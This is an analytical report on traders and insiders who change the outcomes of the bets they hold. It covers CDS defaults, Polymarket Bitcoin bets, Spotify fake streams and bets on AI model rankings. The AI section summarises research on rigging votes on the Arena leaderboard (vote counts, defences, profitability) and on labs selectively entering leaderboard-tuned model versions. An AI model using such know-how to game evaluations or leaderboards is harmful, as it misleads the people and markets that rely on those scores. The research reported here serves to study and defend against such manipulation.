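Hovnanian missed the payment on May 1. On May 30 Solus announced a settlement under which GSO let Hovnanian pay the interest and promised not to support any future missed payment by the company. Hovnanian paid the same day. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) confirms that no credit event (the contract's term for an event that triggers a payout) followed. GSO got no default payout, but Hovnanian kept its cheap loans.

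### Sellers who pay to prevent a default

Protection sellers can also interfere, because they collect fees as long as the borrower survives. In 2016 GSO and another fund, Cyrus, put new money into the Norwegian paper company Norske Skog, on which they had sold protection, to keep it out of bankruptcy. BlueCrest, a fund that had bought protection, stood to lose from the rescue. Two years earlier, BlueCrest was one of three funds that sold protection on the electronics retailer RadioShack and then offered it loans to avoid a default.

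A rescue of this kind keeps the company in business, and in a model built by Danis and Gamba, it can leave everybody better off. The seller puts in money whenever that costs less than paying out on the CDS, so fewer companies fail and lenders charge less for loans. The buyer pays a fee for protection against a default that doesn't happen, but part of that fee pays for the rescue. The result depends on everyone knowing who has sold protection and how much. If they don't, a large seller can pass for a small one, charge a high fee for a risk it intends to remove, and then rescue the company.

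Sellers can also profit without rescuing the borrower. In 2018 Chatham, a fund that had sold protection on the newspaper publisher McClatchy, offered it financing and asked it to move its debt to a subsidiary. The CDS referred to the parent company, which would then have had no debt to default on, while buyers would have had to keep paying for protection. Traders call this tactic orphaning. The parties cancelled the deal a few months later. Jones Day's *CFTC Scrutiny of Opportunistic CDS Strategies Extends Beyond Manufactured Credit Events* (2019) summarises a scheme that CFTC staff described as even more profitable. A seller pays a borrower to postpone its default until the CDS it sold have expired, and meanwhile buys protection covering the later date.

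### Creditors who gain from a failure

A lender that has insured a loan may stop caring whether the borrower survives. Economists call such a lender an empty creditor, because it has the legal powers of a creditor without the usual interest in getting repaid. Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke set out the standard theory in 2011, and Danis and Gamba use a simplified version.

Suppose a company owes a lender $100 million but its business is now worth only $70 million, and liquidating it would destroy all of that value. Without CDS, the lender would accept a reduced repayment, since it would get nothing from liquidation. Now suppose the lender has bought protection on $80 million of the debt. It receives $80 million if the company fails, so it will refuse anything less, and the company can't offer more than $70 million. The company goes under even though both sides could have shared $70 million.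 In the model, the two can make a deal only if

a ≥ hb

where a is the value of the business, b is the debt and h is the insured share of it.

But the lender's toughness also has a benefit. If the business were worth $150 million, its owner might still claim to be unable to pay and ask for a reduction. An insured lender can hold out for at least $80 million, and a lender who expects to recover more will charge less for the loan. Danis and Gamba find that the overall effect can be to raise or lower the company's value.

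The evidence is also mixed. Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang found in 2014 that companies became more likely to go bankrupt after trading in CDS on their debt began. Bedendo and colleagues, who studied distressed companies between January 2007 and June 2011, found no sign that CDS pushed them towards bankruptcy rather than a deal with their lenders.

A creditor with more CDS protection than bonds profits if the borrower fails. The best-known dispute over this involved Windstream, an American telecoms company that moved its network into a separate company in 2015 and leased it back. Two years later the hedge fund Aurelius bought Windstream bonds and CDS, then declared that the 2015 deal had broken the terms of the bonds (Schiller and Berro, 2019, *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million*). A federal court agreed on February 15, 2019. The ruling entitled other creditors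 to demand immediate repayment of about $5.8 billion in loans and bonds, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later. JD Supra's *The Net Short* notes that the company had no operational failures at the time. Bloomberg reported that Windstream's chief executive accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation".

The accusation against Aurelius is harder to support than the one against GSO. Aurelius did not pay Windstream to do anything, and the court found that the breach was real. But the CDS may have changed the reason for enforcing it. An ordinary bondholder would have hesitated to bankrupt a company that was still paying its interest, while a holder of enough CDS would have welcomed the bankruptcy.

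According to Jones Day's *Windstream* (2019), the court held that Windstream had failed to pay in 2017, but ISDA's committee ruled that it had not for the purposes of the CDS, apparently because the committee felt bound by its own earlier decision. The bankruptcy was a separate trigger for CDS payouts. Kramer Levin, a law firm that acted for Aurelius, reports that lenders and borrowers responded by adding clauses to loans and bonds to protect companies from creditors who profit from their failure.

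The nearest thing to an estimate of how often CDS investors intervene is a count by CFTC staff. In a July 2019 statement that Danis and Gamba quote, the staff said they had seen six cases in the ten years after 2006 and 14 in the following two and a half years, a rise from about one every 20 months to about one every two months. The count covers every strategy that worried the staff, including orphaning, but not cases they never noticed. It is still small for a market that Bloomberg put at $11 trillion. The risk is greater for smaller companies, because a single fund can more easily build a dominant position in their CDS. In an earlier version of their paper, Danis and Gamba (2019) found that smaller companies made up a growing share of the most heavily traded names between 2010 and 2018.

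### Were the deals legal?

No court decided whether the deal was legal, because Solus settled. Fletcher (2019), in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps*, argues that such deals "exist in a gray space". In her view, they involve no fraud or lies, the parties generally disclose what the law requires, and the CDS contract did not forbid them. She thinks the contract's duty of good faith would not invalidate them either. She therefore disagrees with the regulators who called them manipulation under existing law.

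She treats the deals as a transfer between buyer and seller, and the borrower gains. She would still like to stop them because they harm outsiders. Investors who have never traded a CDS use CDS prices to judge whether a company is healthy, and an arranged default makes those prices less reliable. She proposes, among other things, widening the legal definition of an artificial price to cover legitimate trades that distort the market.

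Under US law, a regulator generally has to prove that a defendant could influence a price, that the price was artificial, and that the defendant caused and intended this. Kramer Levin's *Opportunistic Strategies in the CDS Market* explains how hard this can be. In a 2018 case, the CFTC accused the trading firm DRW of placing bids that moved a settlement price in its own favour. The judge ruled for DRW because it had a genuine business reason for the bids, and he held that intending to move a price doesn't make the price artificial. GSO could have argued similarly that it made a real loan to a company that needed one. The CFTC might have answered that no company with cash in the bank has a business reason to default on a debt to its own subsidiary, though Hovnanian did have one, because defaulting got it the cheap loan.

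Defenders of the deals add that CDS traders are professionals who could read the contract. GSO's expert argued that sellers can estimate the risk of an arranged default and charge for it, and that the market had carried on after Codere and iHeart. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found this plausible in 2018, noting that the cases were few and that each involved a financially strained company that was willing to take part because it needed money.

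Danis and Gamba extend the pricing argument in their *Internet Appendix to "Dark Knights"*. If sellers knew exactly who was buying and why, they would charge enough in advance to make an arranged default unprofitable. Such defaults can therefore succeed only when sellers make a mistake or can't tell a scheming buyer from an ordinary one. The second possibility weakens the defence, because ordinary buyers then help to pay for the scheme. Suppose 5% of buyers can arrange a default that pays 50 cents per dollar of notional. A seller who can't identify them has to charge every buyer about 2.5 cents more per dollar, including a pension fund that only wants to insure its bonds. Danis and Gamba do not claim that arranged defaults benefit anyone overall, but they doubt that new legislation is necessary.

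### The 2019 repair

In June 2019 the heads of the SEC, the CFTC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority promised in their *Joint Statement on Opportunistic Strategies in the Credit Derivatives Market* to work together against "opportunistic strategies" in CDS. ISDA published new contract terms the following month. They include a credit deterioration requirement, under which a missed payment counts as a default only if it results from or causes a worsening of the borrower's finances. Clifford Chance reports that the terms took effect on January 27, 2020, and that more than 1,300 parties had agreed to apply them to their existing contracts.

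A guidance note helps the committee to apply the test. ISDA (2019) set out these signs of an arranged default in the March draft of the note:

- The borrower missed the payment under an agreement whose essential purpose was to trigger a CDS payout.
- As part of that agreement, it issued new debt that was likely to set a low recovery price.
- Its other lenders did not gain the right to demand early repayment.
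- It had enough cash to pay.
- It paid soon after the grace period ended.
- The debt belonged to an affiliate or to someone else unlikely to enforce it.

The Hovnanian deal fits nearly all of ISDA's signs of an arranged default, which is unsurprising because ISDA wrote them after the deal. Signs of a genuine default include an earlier announcement of financial distress, a failed attempt to refinance, and debt spread among several holders. A separate change makes it harder to lower the recovery price by issuing bonds at a deep discount.

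Codere would be harder to judge under the new terms. The draft note makes an exception for a company that would probably go bankrupt without a genuine restructuring of its debts. Such a company may agree to miss a payment so that creditors who hold CDS get paid and stop opposing the restructuring. The exception is a sensible answer to the empty creditor problem, but a trader may still be able to arrange a default with a borrower who is desperate enough.

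Secrecy also helps the traders, because the committee doesn't have to investigate and may presume that a default is genuine if nobody gives it evidence to the contrary. Hovnanian disclosed its promise to miss the payment, but a borrower with an unwritten understanding might escape notice.

The main objection is that the new test replaces a clear rule with a judgement. Under the old terms, the committee only had to establish whether the borrower had missed a payment of at least $1 million. Pickel told the court in 2018 that traders needed that certainty, and that banning arranged defaults would require the committee to look into a borrower's motives. ISDA admits its test introduces "an element of subjectivity" but sees this as an advantage, because a trader who can't be sure of the payout has less reason to pay for a default. The same uncertainty also affects an honest lender whose borrower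 misses a payment in unusual circumstances. Thursfield (2019), in *Credit event decision-making remains challenging*, reports a legal expert's view that the new process is arguably less certain in some areas.

The regulators welcomed the change, but the CFTC (2019) warned in September that it would leave many of their concerns unaddressed. The change does not cover orphaning, for example, or sellers who pay to postpone a default. In June 2023 the SEC adopted another rule, 9j-1, which prohibits manipulating the price of a CDS on a single company or any payment under it. Because the rule covers payments, it may help the SEC act against a deal like Hovnanian's, which was meant to create a payout and increase its size.

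It is hard to say how much of the deterrence comes from these rules. GSO gave up the Hovnanian default before either rule existed, while it faced a lawsuit and a public warning from the CFTC. Sellers have also had time to learn the signs of an arranged default. Danis and Gamba suggest that ISDA's fix may be enough, and that only further arranged defaults would show that it isn't. That test is reasonable for deals as visible as Hovnanian's, but it would miss secret ones.

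### What carries over to AI forecasts

As with a CDS, people bet on both sides of a contract on the release of an AI model, and the event depends on a company that has no part in the bet and may be able to trigger it at little expense. A trader with a large Yes position could offer a lab cheap financing or discounted computing power if it released a model by a certain date. If the contract counted an open waiting list as a release, the lab might satisfy it as easily as Hovnanian missed a $1.04 million payment. Holders of No could make a rival offer, as Solus did, and the lab could take the better one.

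The sums at stake in AI forecasts are much smaller, at least for now. GSO had $333 million of protection, while the GPT-5 contract was far too small to tempt a lab. A trader could more easily afford to pay one employee, but the deal would have to be secret. Hovnanian's managers could defend their deal to shareholders because the company itself got the cheap loan.

A manipulator also has fewer ways to profit from an event contract that pays a fixed $1. GSO planned both to cause the default and to increase the swaps' payout by adding the cheap notes. A trader holding Yes can only cause the event, not increase the payout, unless the contract pays according to a measured result.

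ISDA's fix would be hard to copy in markets on AI launch dates. Its committee can check a missed payment against the borrower's accounts, because a default is supposed to reflect financial trouble. Labs move launch dates for many ordinary reasons, and an exchange would have no comparable record to show whether a trader had paid a lab to move one.

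## Do traders in today's prediction markets change the outcomes?

Some traders almost certainly do change the outcomes they bet on. Hovnanian announced its default in advance, but traders in prediction markets seldom announce such plans, so researchers have to look for signs of them in trading records. The clearest signs come from Polymarket's bets on whether Bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu found that after Polymarket launched these bets, bursts of Bitcoin trading began to occur in the last few seconds before the bets settled. The side that a burst favoured won far more often than it otherwise would have.

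### A bet on five minutes of Bitcoin

Polymarket starts a new bet on Bitcoin's price every five minutes, day and night. An "Up" contract pays $1 if the price at the end of the five minutes is at or above the price at the start. Otherwise, a "Down" contract pays $1. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled each bet by comparing a single price reading from the start with a single reading from the end.

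The readings come from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges. A manipulator who moves the price enough on Binance alone, the biggest exchange, also moves the combined price, because traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges keep the prices very close together. Binance's price finished on the winning side of the bet about 85% of the time, and the exceptions were bets in which Bitcoin had barely moved.

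A manipulator doesn't have to outweigh five minutes of Bitcoin trading to change the outcome of a bet. Half the time, Bitcoin ends the period less than 0.07% from where it began, so a small push to its price in the last few seconds can turn a worthless contract into one worth $1. The plan is therefore more practical than it looks from the sums involved, which are about 105,000 contracts worth at most $1 each in a typical bet and about $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance in the same five minutes.

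Polymarket launched the contract on February 12, 2026, which created a natural experiment. Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 56 days after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any short-term Bitcoin bets of this kind. They measured net order flow on Binance, the difference in value between buy and sell orders. In 2025, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period was similar to that in the rest of the period. After the launch, net order flow in those ten seconds was about 50% higher, relative to the rest of the period, than it had been in 2025.

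### Was it news or hedging?

Some of the late price movement quickly reversed, which suggests that not all of the extra orders came from traders with fresh news about Bitcoin, since news should move a price permanently. About a tenth of the price change in the last ten seconds disappeared within ten seconds after the close, and about a quarter did when the bet was still near even. There was no reversal in 2025. Most of the price change lasted longer than ten seconds, so some of the late trading was probably ordinary.

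The late orders were also largest where pushing Bitcoin's price would be most useful. In about 6% of bets, Up still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in those bets as in the rest. A bet is undecided when Bitcoin is near its price of five minutes earlier, and there is no obvious reason for news to arrive mainly at those moments.

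Dai, Jia and Yu looked for the bets in which a push was most likely by dividing the net order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same bet. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 bets, as manipulated. The final flow in these bets was at least 16 times the typical level and averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in the other bets. A disproportionate number of them came overnight or at weekends, when a given order moves the price further.

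The measure doesn't account for the contract's price or which side won. The table shows how often the underdog won, grouped by the favourite's price ten seconds before the close.

| Price of the favourite | Underdog's wins in normal bets | Underdog's wins after a burst in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70 cents | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80 cents | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90 cents | 9% | 54% |
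| 90 cents or more | 1% | 34% |

A favourite priced at 90 cents or more normally lost one time in a hundred, but about one time in three when a burst went against it. There were 304 such bursts in eight weeks, so about 100 of those favourites lost. The table alone doesn't prove intent, because any large order moves the price, whatever the trader's reason.

Hedging is one innocent reason for a large late order. A market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell, may have sold many Up contracts and stand to lose if Bitcoin rises. He could protect himself by buying Bitcoin, which would push the price up even though he didn't intend to change the result.

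Dai, Jia and Yu give good reasons to doubt this explanation. When the favourite costs more than 90 cents, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of either contract, so there is almost nothing to hedge. Yet favourites at that price lost a third of the time when a burst went against them. Market makers also build up their positions gradually, whereas nearly all the Bitcoin buying came at the end. In bets with an upward burst, market makers entered the last ten seconds having together sold only about 1,350 more Up contracts than they had bought, so they could lose at most about $1,400. If buying and then reselling $1.7 million of Bitcoin cost even 0.1% of that amount, the hedge would cost more than the loss it prevented.

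### Who won the money?

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can work out how much each wallet (a trader's account) won or lost. Dai, Jia and Yu classed a wallet as a manipulator's if it was used in at least five of the manipulated bets and made at least $2,000 on them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this test. These wallets made $8.2 million on the manipulated bets and roughly broke even on the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the manipulated bets, and market makers lost $0.6 million.

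This method's weakness is that it identifies manipulators by their profits. Among 243,000 wallets, some will do well on any set of 1,613 bets by luck, and those wallets would also tend to break even on their other bets. Changing the two cut-offs gives totals between $4.1 million and $10 million, but every version still selects wallets by their profits.

Polymarket changed the settlement rule in August 2026, and the late bursts largely stopped. Data from after the change therefore give a rough idea of how much luck matters. Dai, Jia and Yu applied the same profit test to the tenth of bets with the most lopsided Bitcoin trading in their last minute. Over 79 days after the change, they identified 184 wallets with gains of $1.1 million, compared with 921 wallets with gains of $7.4 million in the 79 days before it. Trading per bet fell by more than a third between the two periods, which explains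 part of the difference. Even so, luck probably accounts for only a minority of the earlier gains.

It is also unclear whether the people who won the bets were the ones who pushed the price. The Binance records do not identify traders, and some of the winners may have noticed the pattern and followed it.

The $8.2 million is before subtracting Polymarket's fees and the cost of the pushes. The 821 wallets won an average of about $5,100 per manipulated bet, while the average burst was $1.7 million. Buying and reselling that much Bitcoin would have to cost about 0.3% of its value to cancel out the winnings. That is more than four times Bitcoin's typical move in five minutes, so the pushes were probably profitable, but nobody has shown by how much.

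This is a clear example of empty fulfilment, because nothing about Bitcoin had changed.

### Who pays, and why manipulators hold back

Dai, Jia and Yu also built a model to show who loses money to the manipulation. It starts with someone buying an Up contract for 50 cents. The buyer is usually an ordinary trader but occasionally a manipulator, and nobody else can tell which. Two Bitcoin orders follow, one early and one just before the close. Some Bitcoin orders come from people who know whether Bitcoin is worth more or less than its price, so the Bitcoin dealer raises his price after a buy order and lowers it after a sell order. Up wins if the price ends well above where it started, but either side may win if the price ends very close to that point.

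Suppose the early order is a sell and the late one is a buy. If nobody ever manipulated, the two orders would cancel out and Up would win half the time. But the dealer has seen someone buy Up, and he knows that the late order may only be that person's attempt to push the price up. So he raises his price by less than he otherwise would, and it ends slightly below where it started. With the numbers in the paper's example, Up wins only about 37% of the time.

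An ordinary buyer's chance of winning, averaged over all the possible orders, falls from 50% to 47%, but the contract still costs 50 cents. He pays for the manipulation even when no manipulator is involved in his own bet, because the dealer can't rule one out.

A manipulator can place the late order herself, so the contract is worth more to her, about 69 cents in the example. She pays 50 cents for it and an average of 14 cents for pushing, which leaves her about 5 cents. If the early order has already moved the price her way, she does nothing, because pushing would waste money. She enters only about 4% of the bets, because the dealer would discount late orders more heavily if she entered more often.

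The market maker who sells the contracts also gains. An Up contract is worth about 48 cents on average, counting both kinds of buyer, but it sells for 50. Competition can't bring the price down to 48 cents, because Down contracts are overpriced in the same way. If both cost 48 cents, anyone could buy one of each for 96 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar. In the example, the market maker gets nearly three quarters of what ordinary buyers lose, and the manipulator keeps only about 7%. The rest goes to the Bitcoin dealer as the manipulator's cost of pushing the price.

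The model assumes that dealers know how often the manipulator enters. That is plausible here, since Polymarket runs 288 of these bets a day and anyone can study the results. Market makers made $3.1 million on the normal bets and lost $0.6 million on the manipulated ones, which fits a model in which they gain from ordinary buyers and lose to manipulators. This evidence is harder to interpret, though, because they would have expected to earn something from normal trading anyway. They also protected themselves by withdrawing many of their offers near the close when a bet was undecided, which the model leaves out.

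### Longer bets and an averaged price

In the model, manipulation becomes less profitable as the bet gets longer. More trading happens before the close, so the price is more likely to have moved well away from its starting point, and one push to the price seldom changes the result. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, launched in October 2025, allows a test of this because it used the same price source and settlement rule as the five-minute contract. Net order flow rose by only about 7% in the last ten seconds before it settled, with no detectable effect on the price. Low stakes don't explain the difference between the two, since the fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of its type until the five-minute one arrived.

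A later rule change at Polymarket tested another remedy, settling contracts on average prices. Dai, Jia and Yu posted the first version of their paper on June 30, 2026, Bloomberg reported on it in July, and Polymarket announced the change at the end of that month. Since August 14, it has settled the five-minute contract on 60-second averages. A ten-second push now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

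After the switch, the pushes largely stopped working. In the 79 days before it, when a burst went against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more, the bet was overturned 27% of the time. In the 79 days after August 14, the figure was 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in normal bets. Order flow had also been rising more than three times as much in undecided bets as in other bets, and that extra flow disappeared.

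The 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million on manipulated bets before the switch made about $8,000 on such bets afterwards, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. Wallets that had won by luck would also have stopped winning, so this drop is weaker evidence than the disappearance of the late orders, which doesn't depend on how the wallets were chosen.

A manipulator could respond by spreading her trades over the whole minute. Dai, Jia and Yu found little sign of this. Some order flow moved to earlier in the minute, but this earlier flow was no heavier in undecided bets than in others. In the bets with the most lopsided trading over the last minute, winners took about 13 cents per dollar traded, compared with 12 cents in the rest.

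Other exchanges are introducing similar products. Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute bets on gold and silver in August 2026, and US regulators have approved yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index. The Nasdaq options look safer because they run for at least a week and settle on a closing auction that combines many investors' orders.

### Fake listeners on Spotify

Some contracts depend on what large numbers of people do, such as voting on an AI leaderboard or playing a song, and a manipulator may be able to fake that activity. On June 29, 2026, Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" reached No. 1 on Spotify's daily US chart after its streams jumped by about 70% in a day. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it believed were artificial, and the song fell back to No. 4, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on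 prediction market*.

The jump came just in time to benefit anyone who had bet on the song. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation* reports that in the week before, Kalshi traders had put the song's chance of reaching No. 1 by the end of June at about 2.5%, and that people who bet on it that week would have made about 20 times their stake. Music Business Worldwide instead describes the contract as a bet on June's most-streamed song in the US, with about $3 million in trading.

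The cost of the fake streams isn't public. A bettor who managed to stake $10,000 at those odds would have made about $200,000, so buying 500,000 streams would have been profitable if each cost less than about 40 cents.

There is no proof that a bettor was responsible. Bland (2026) points out in *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* that WIRED confirmed that bots had streamed the song, but not that Kalshi traders had deployed them. Somebody may have used the bots to promote the song, although there is no suggestion that Todd or his team took part. Kalshi said it was investigating. Its records should show who placed large bets before the jump, but those bettors could have been lucky, so investigators would also need to find out who paid for the bots.

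Another trader, Caleb Davies, who has made more than $1 million on Kalshi and Polymarket, was one of the first people to raise the alarm. He put the odds of such a jump happening by chance at about 1 in 77 octillion, according to *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* (Gil, 2026). That figure assumes that daily changes in streams follow a bell curve, which is doubtful because songs can go viral overnight. But he was right to be suspicious, and he noticed the problem before Spotify corrected its chart.

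CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026) reported that Spotify removed the streams on Wednesday. Kalshi had already paid out on the inflated figures, so the correction came too late for the bettors on the losing side. In a first-person article for InGame, a trader describes suspecting fake streams on two other songs, alerting Spotify and Kalshi, and asking Kalshi to delay payment until it had investigated. A delay of a few days would have been enough to settle the "Earrings" contract on the corrected chart.

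### The last words of an earnings call

In a "mention market", traders bet on which words somebody will say in public. In October 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket both had mention markets on the quarterly earnings call of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. DL News reported that at the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been distracted by following the bets. He then finished with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", which were part of an $84,000 betting market, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

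This took Armstrong a few seconds and perhaps embarrassed him a little. Because of him, some traders won their bets on words that nobody had yet said, and the traders on the other side lost. There is no public evidence that he had bet on the market, and the money in it was trivial for the head of a company worth about $90 billion. If he had no money on it, this wasn't outcome manipulation in the strict sense. Fortune (2025) treated it mostly as a joke and chose a post about it as its meme of the week.

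Armstrong told everyone on the call what he was doing. An employee who had bet that "staking" would be said and had helped write the chief executive's remarks could have put the word in an ordinary sentence, and nobody would have had reason to notice.

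## Which bets on AI can be moved, by whom and at what cost?

The chief executive of an AI lab could do what Armstrong did, but most bets on AI depend on outcomes that are harder to change than a closing remark. Traders bet on which company has the top-ranked model, how a new model will score, when it will come out, and what a lab will be worth when it goes public. Both the cost of influencing the result and the people who can do it vary with the kind of bet.

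| What settles the bet | Who can move it | How cheaply | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on a public leaderboard | Organised voters; labs, through the models they enter | Probably thousands of votes for an outsider; little for a lab with a model ready | The leaderboard's operator might; other traders probably not |
| A new model's first leaderboard score | Mainly the lab | Little, because the score rests on few votes | Hard to tell from luck |
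| Score on a fixed test | Labs; whoever runs the test | The cost of releasing or adjusting a model | Sometimes, if the public version does worse |
| Release date | Executives, staff who can object, governments | Cheap to delay, harder to speed up | Seldom |
| Company event, such as a stock market listing | Executives, bankers, large investors | Usually far more than the bet is worth | The event, yes; the motive, perhaps not |
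| An executive's words | The speaker and whoever drafts the remarks | Almost nothing | Only if somebody admits it |

These are rough judgements. The best evidence is on leaderboards, because researchers have counted the votes a manipulator would need.

### How Arena settles a bet

The best-known leaderboard contracts use Arena, which used to be called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. It then gives every model a score, choosing the scores that best fit all the votes. If two models have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

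1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its comparisons with the other model. With a 10-point lead, it wins about 51.4%.

Struct's *Best AI model on June 20* reproduces the rules of a one-day Polymarket contract. Polymarket checks Arena's overall table for text models at noon Eastern time, and the model with the highest rank wins. If two models tie on rank, the one with the higher score wins, including decimals the table doesn't show. If their scores are also equal, alphabetical order decides. A lead of a fraction of a point can therefore decide which bettors get the whole dollar, even though no user could tell the two models apart.

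The rules also require the contract to settle on the ranking with "style control" off. Style control is Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers, which can sway voters. Without it, a lab can gain more by making its answers longer or neater.

Other contracts have had looser rules. Struct shows that one from November 2025 settled ties by company name, so Google would have beaten xAI. Another paid if a company had the top score "by" December 31, 2025, and a tie for first was enough. Read literally, that rule would have counted a lead at any moment before the deadline, so a manipulator would not have needed to keep the lead until a particular noon.

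### What would fake votes cost?

Two studies from 2025 estimated how many votes it would take to move a model up the leaderboard. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of Arena. They assumed that the site has no bot protection or similar defences.

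The figure of a thousand votes counts only votes in comparisons that seem to include the manipulator's target model. Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so each appeared in only about 1% of comparisons on average. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimate that Huang's approach would take more than 10,000 comparisons to lift a low-ranked model by one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. The best models appear more often than average, so a manipulator would wait less time for a contender to come up, but these models also collect honest votes faster.

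Min and colleagues then tested more efficient approaches on a simulated leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Hundreds of votes could move some models. With 20,000 votes and perfect knowledge of which model was which, the gain averaged about ten places. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places.

These results mostly concern models in the middle or lower part of the table. In several of the tests, the model started in 92nd place. A bettor usually needs first place, and a climb from 92nd to 82nd is a poor guide to the cost of overtaking the leader. That depends on how far ahead the leader is and how many votes it already has.

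Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users when Huang and colleagues began working with its developers. When the researchers published their paper, Arena was also adding login requirements and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to stop bots. They concluded that the defences substantially increase the cost of an attack.

Min and colleagues, who had warned Arena in September 2024, were less reassured by the defences they tried in simulation. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one crude strategy. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results worked less well against the best strategies, cutting their gain from about ten places to six or seven even at the strictest setting. That filter would be weaker still at the top of the table, because when two models are almost equally good, a vote for either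 looks normal.

Nobody outside Arena seems to know what an attack would cost today. Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, makes this point about both studies. People have claimed online that somebody rigged the ranking to win a bet, but there is no public proof.

### What could a trader win?

The one-day contract for June 20 had only $8,000 in trading from 105 traders. About $2,400 of that was on the second favourite, at a final price of 12 cents. A manipulator who made all of those purchases at 12 cents would have held 20,000 contracts and made $17,600 if the second favourite won. If she needed 20,000 comparisons to make it win, she could have spent up to 88 cents on each. More realistically, she might have bought a tenth as many contracts before the price rose, and could then have spent only about 9 cents per comparison. At one minute each, the comparisons would have taken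 more than 300 hours, so a profit seems unlikely.

Monthly contracts are larger. According to Struct, traders put more than $1.8 million through a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that mid-October prices for that month's contract implied a 70% chance for Google and 23% for Anthropic. Suppose a trader had bought 40,000 Anthropic contracts at an average of 25 cents, spending $10,000, and could have raised Anthropic's chance to 60%. Her expected gain before the cost of the votes would have been 40,000 × (0.60 − 0.25) = $14,000, or 70 cents for each of 20,000 comparisons.

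That could be enough to tempt somebody, particularly if she could use the same accounts for next month's bet. But the calculation holds only if Arena would count her votes, 20,000 comparisons would close the gap, and other traders would sell her 40,000 contracts near the current price.

Trading volume is a poor guide to whether that last assumption holds, because it adds up every past trade, including those made when the result was almost certain. In the market on the top score by the end of 2025, one trader paid about $3,390 for "No" contracts at 99.9 cents each, according to Struct. The full amount counted toward volume, although the buyer could make only about $3.40 from it. Manipulators care instead about the depth of the order book, meaning how many contracts other people are offering at each price.

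There are few public figures on market depth. Struct lists no liquidity for a contract on whether Meta's Muse Spark would lead on May 23, 2026, but that may be because trading had ended. The contract had attracted only 21 traders and $274.

Another clue to how easily a bet can be moved is how much Yes and No together cost above $1. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be* offered Yes on the most popular range at 68.3 cents and No at 37.3 cents, so a trader who bought both would have paid $1.056 for a certain dollar. Although the market had $319,365 in total volume across all its ranges, anyone who bought Yes and immediately sold it would have lost about 5.6 cents per contract. A large order would probably have lost more per contract.

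### What a lab can choose

A lab can improve its Arena ranking without fake votes, because it decides which model to enter and when. Arena lets labs test unreleased models anonymously on its users. A lab can try several versions, see how each scores and release the one voters like best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued that this favours large labs. According to The Decoder, the researchers analysed more than two million comparisons and found that Meta had tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten models between January and March 2025, and Amazon tested seven. The researchers estimated that entering ten versions could add about 100 points to a lab's best score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly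 on these scores, so labs have a much stronger reason to seek a high score than any bet would give them.

Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimated about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any lab may test as many versions as Arena has room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025.

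Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. With 3,000 votes per version, luck typically moves a score by about 6 points. The luckiest of ten identical versions would therefore score about 10 points too high on average, which is close to Arena's estimate and far below 100. To gain 100 points, a lab would need some versions that voters liked much more than others. That gain would not shrink with more votes, because voters would actually prefer the chosen version.

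The version of a model entered on a leaderboard may differ from the one the public gets. Meta acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it. A bet that settled on the first score would have paid out on a version most users never had. There is no sign that Meta had betting in mind.

Even Arena's 11 points could decide a bet. Arena promised to mark scores as provisional, but only if the lab had tested more than ten versions at once, and only until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes. The rules that Struct reproduces make no exception for provisional scores.

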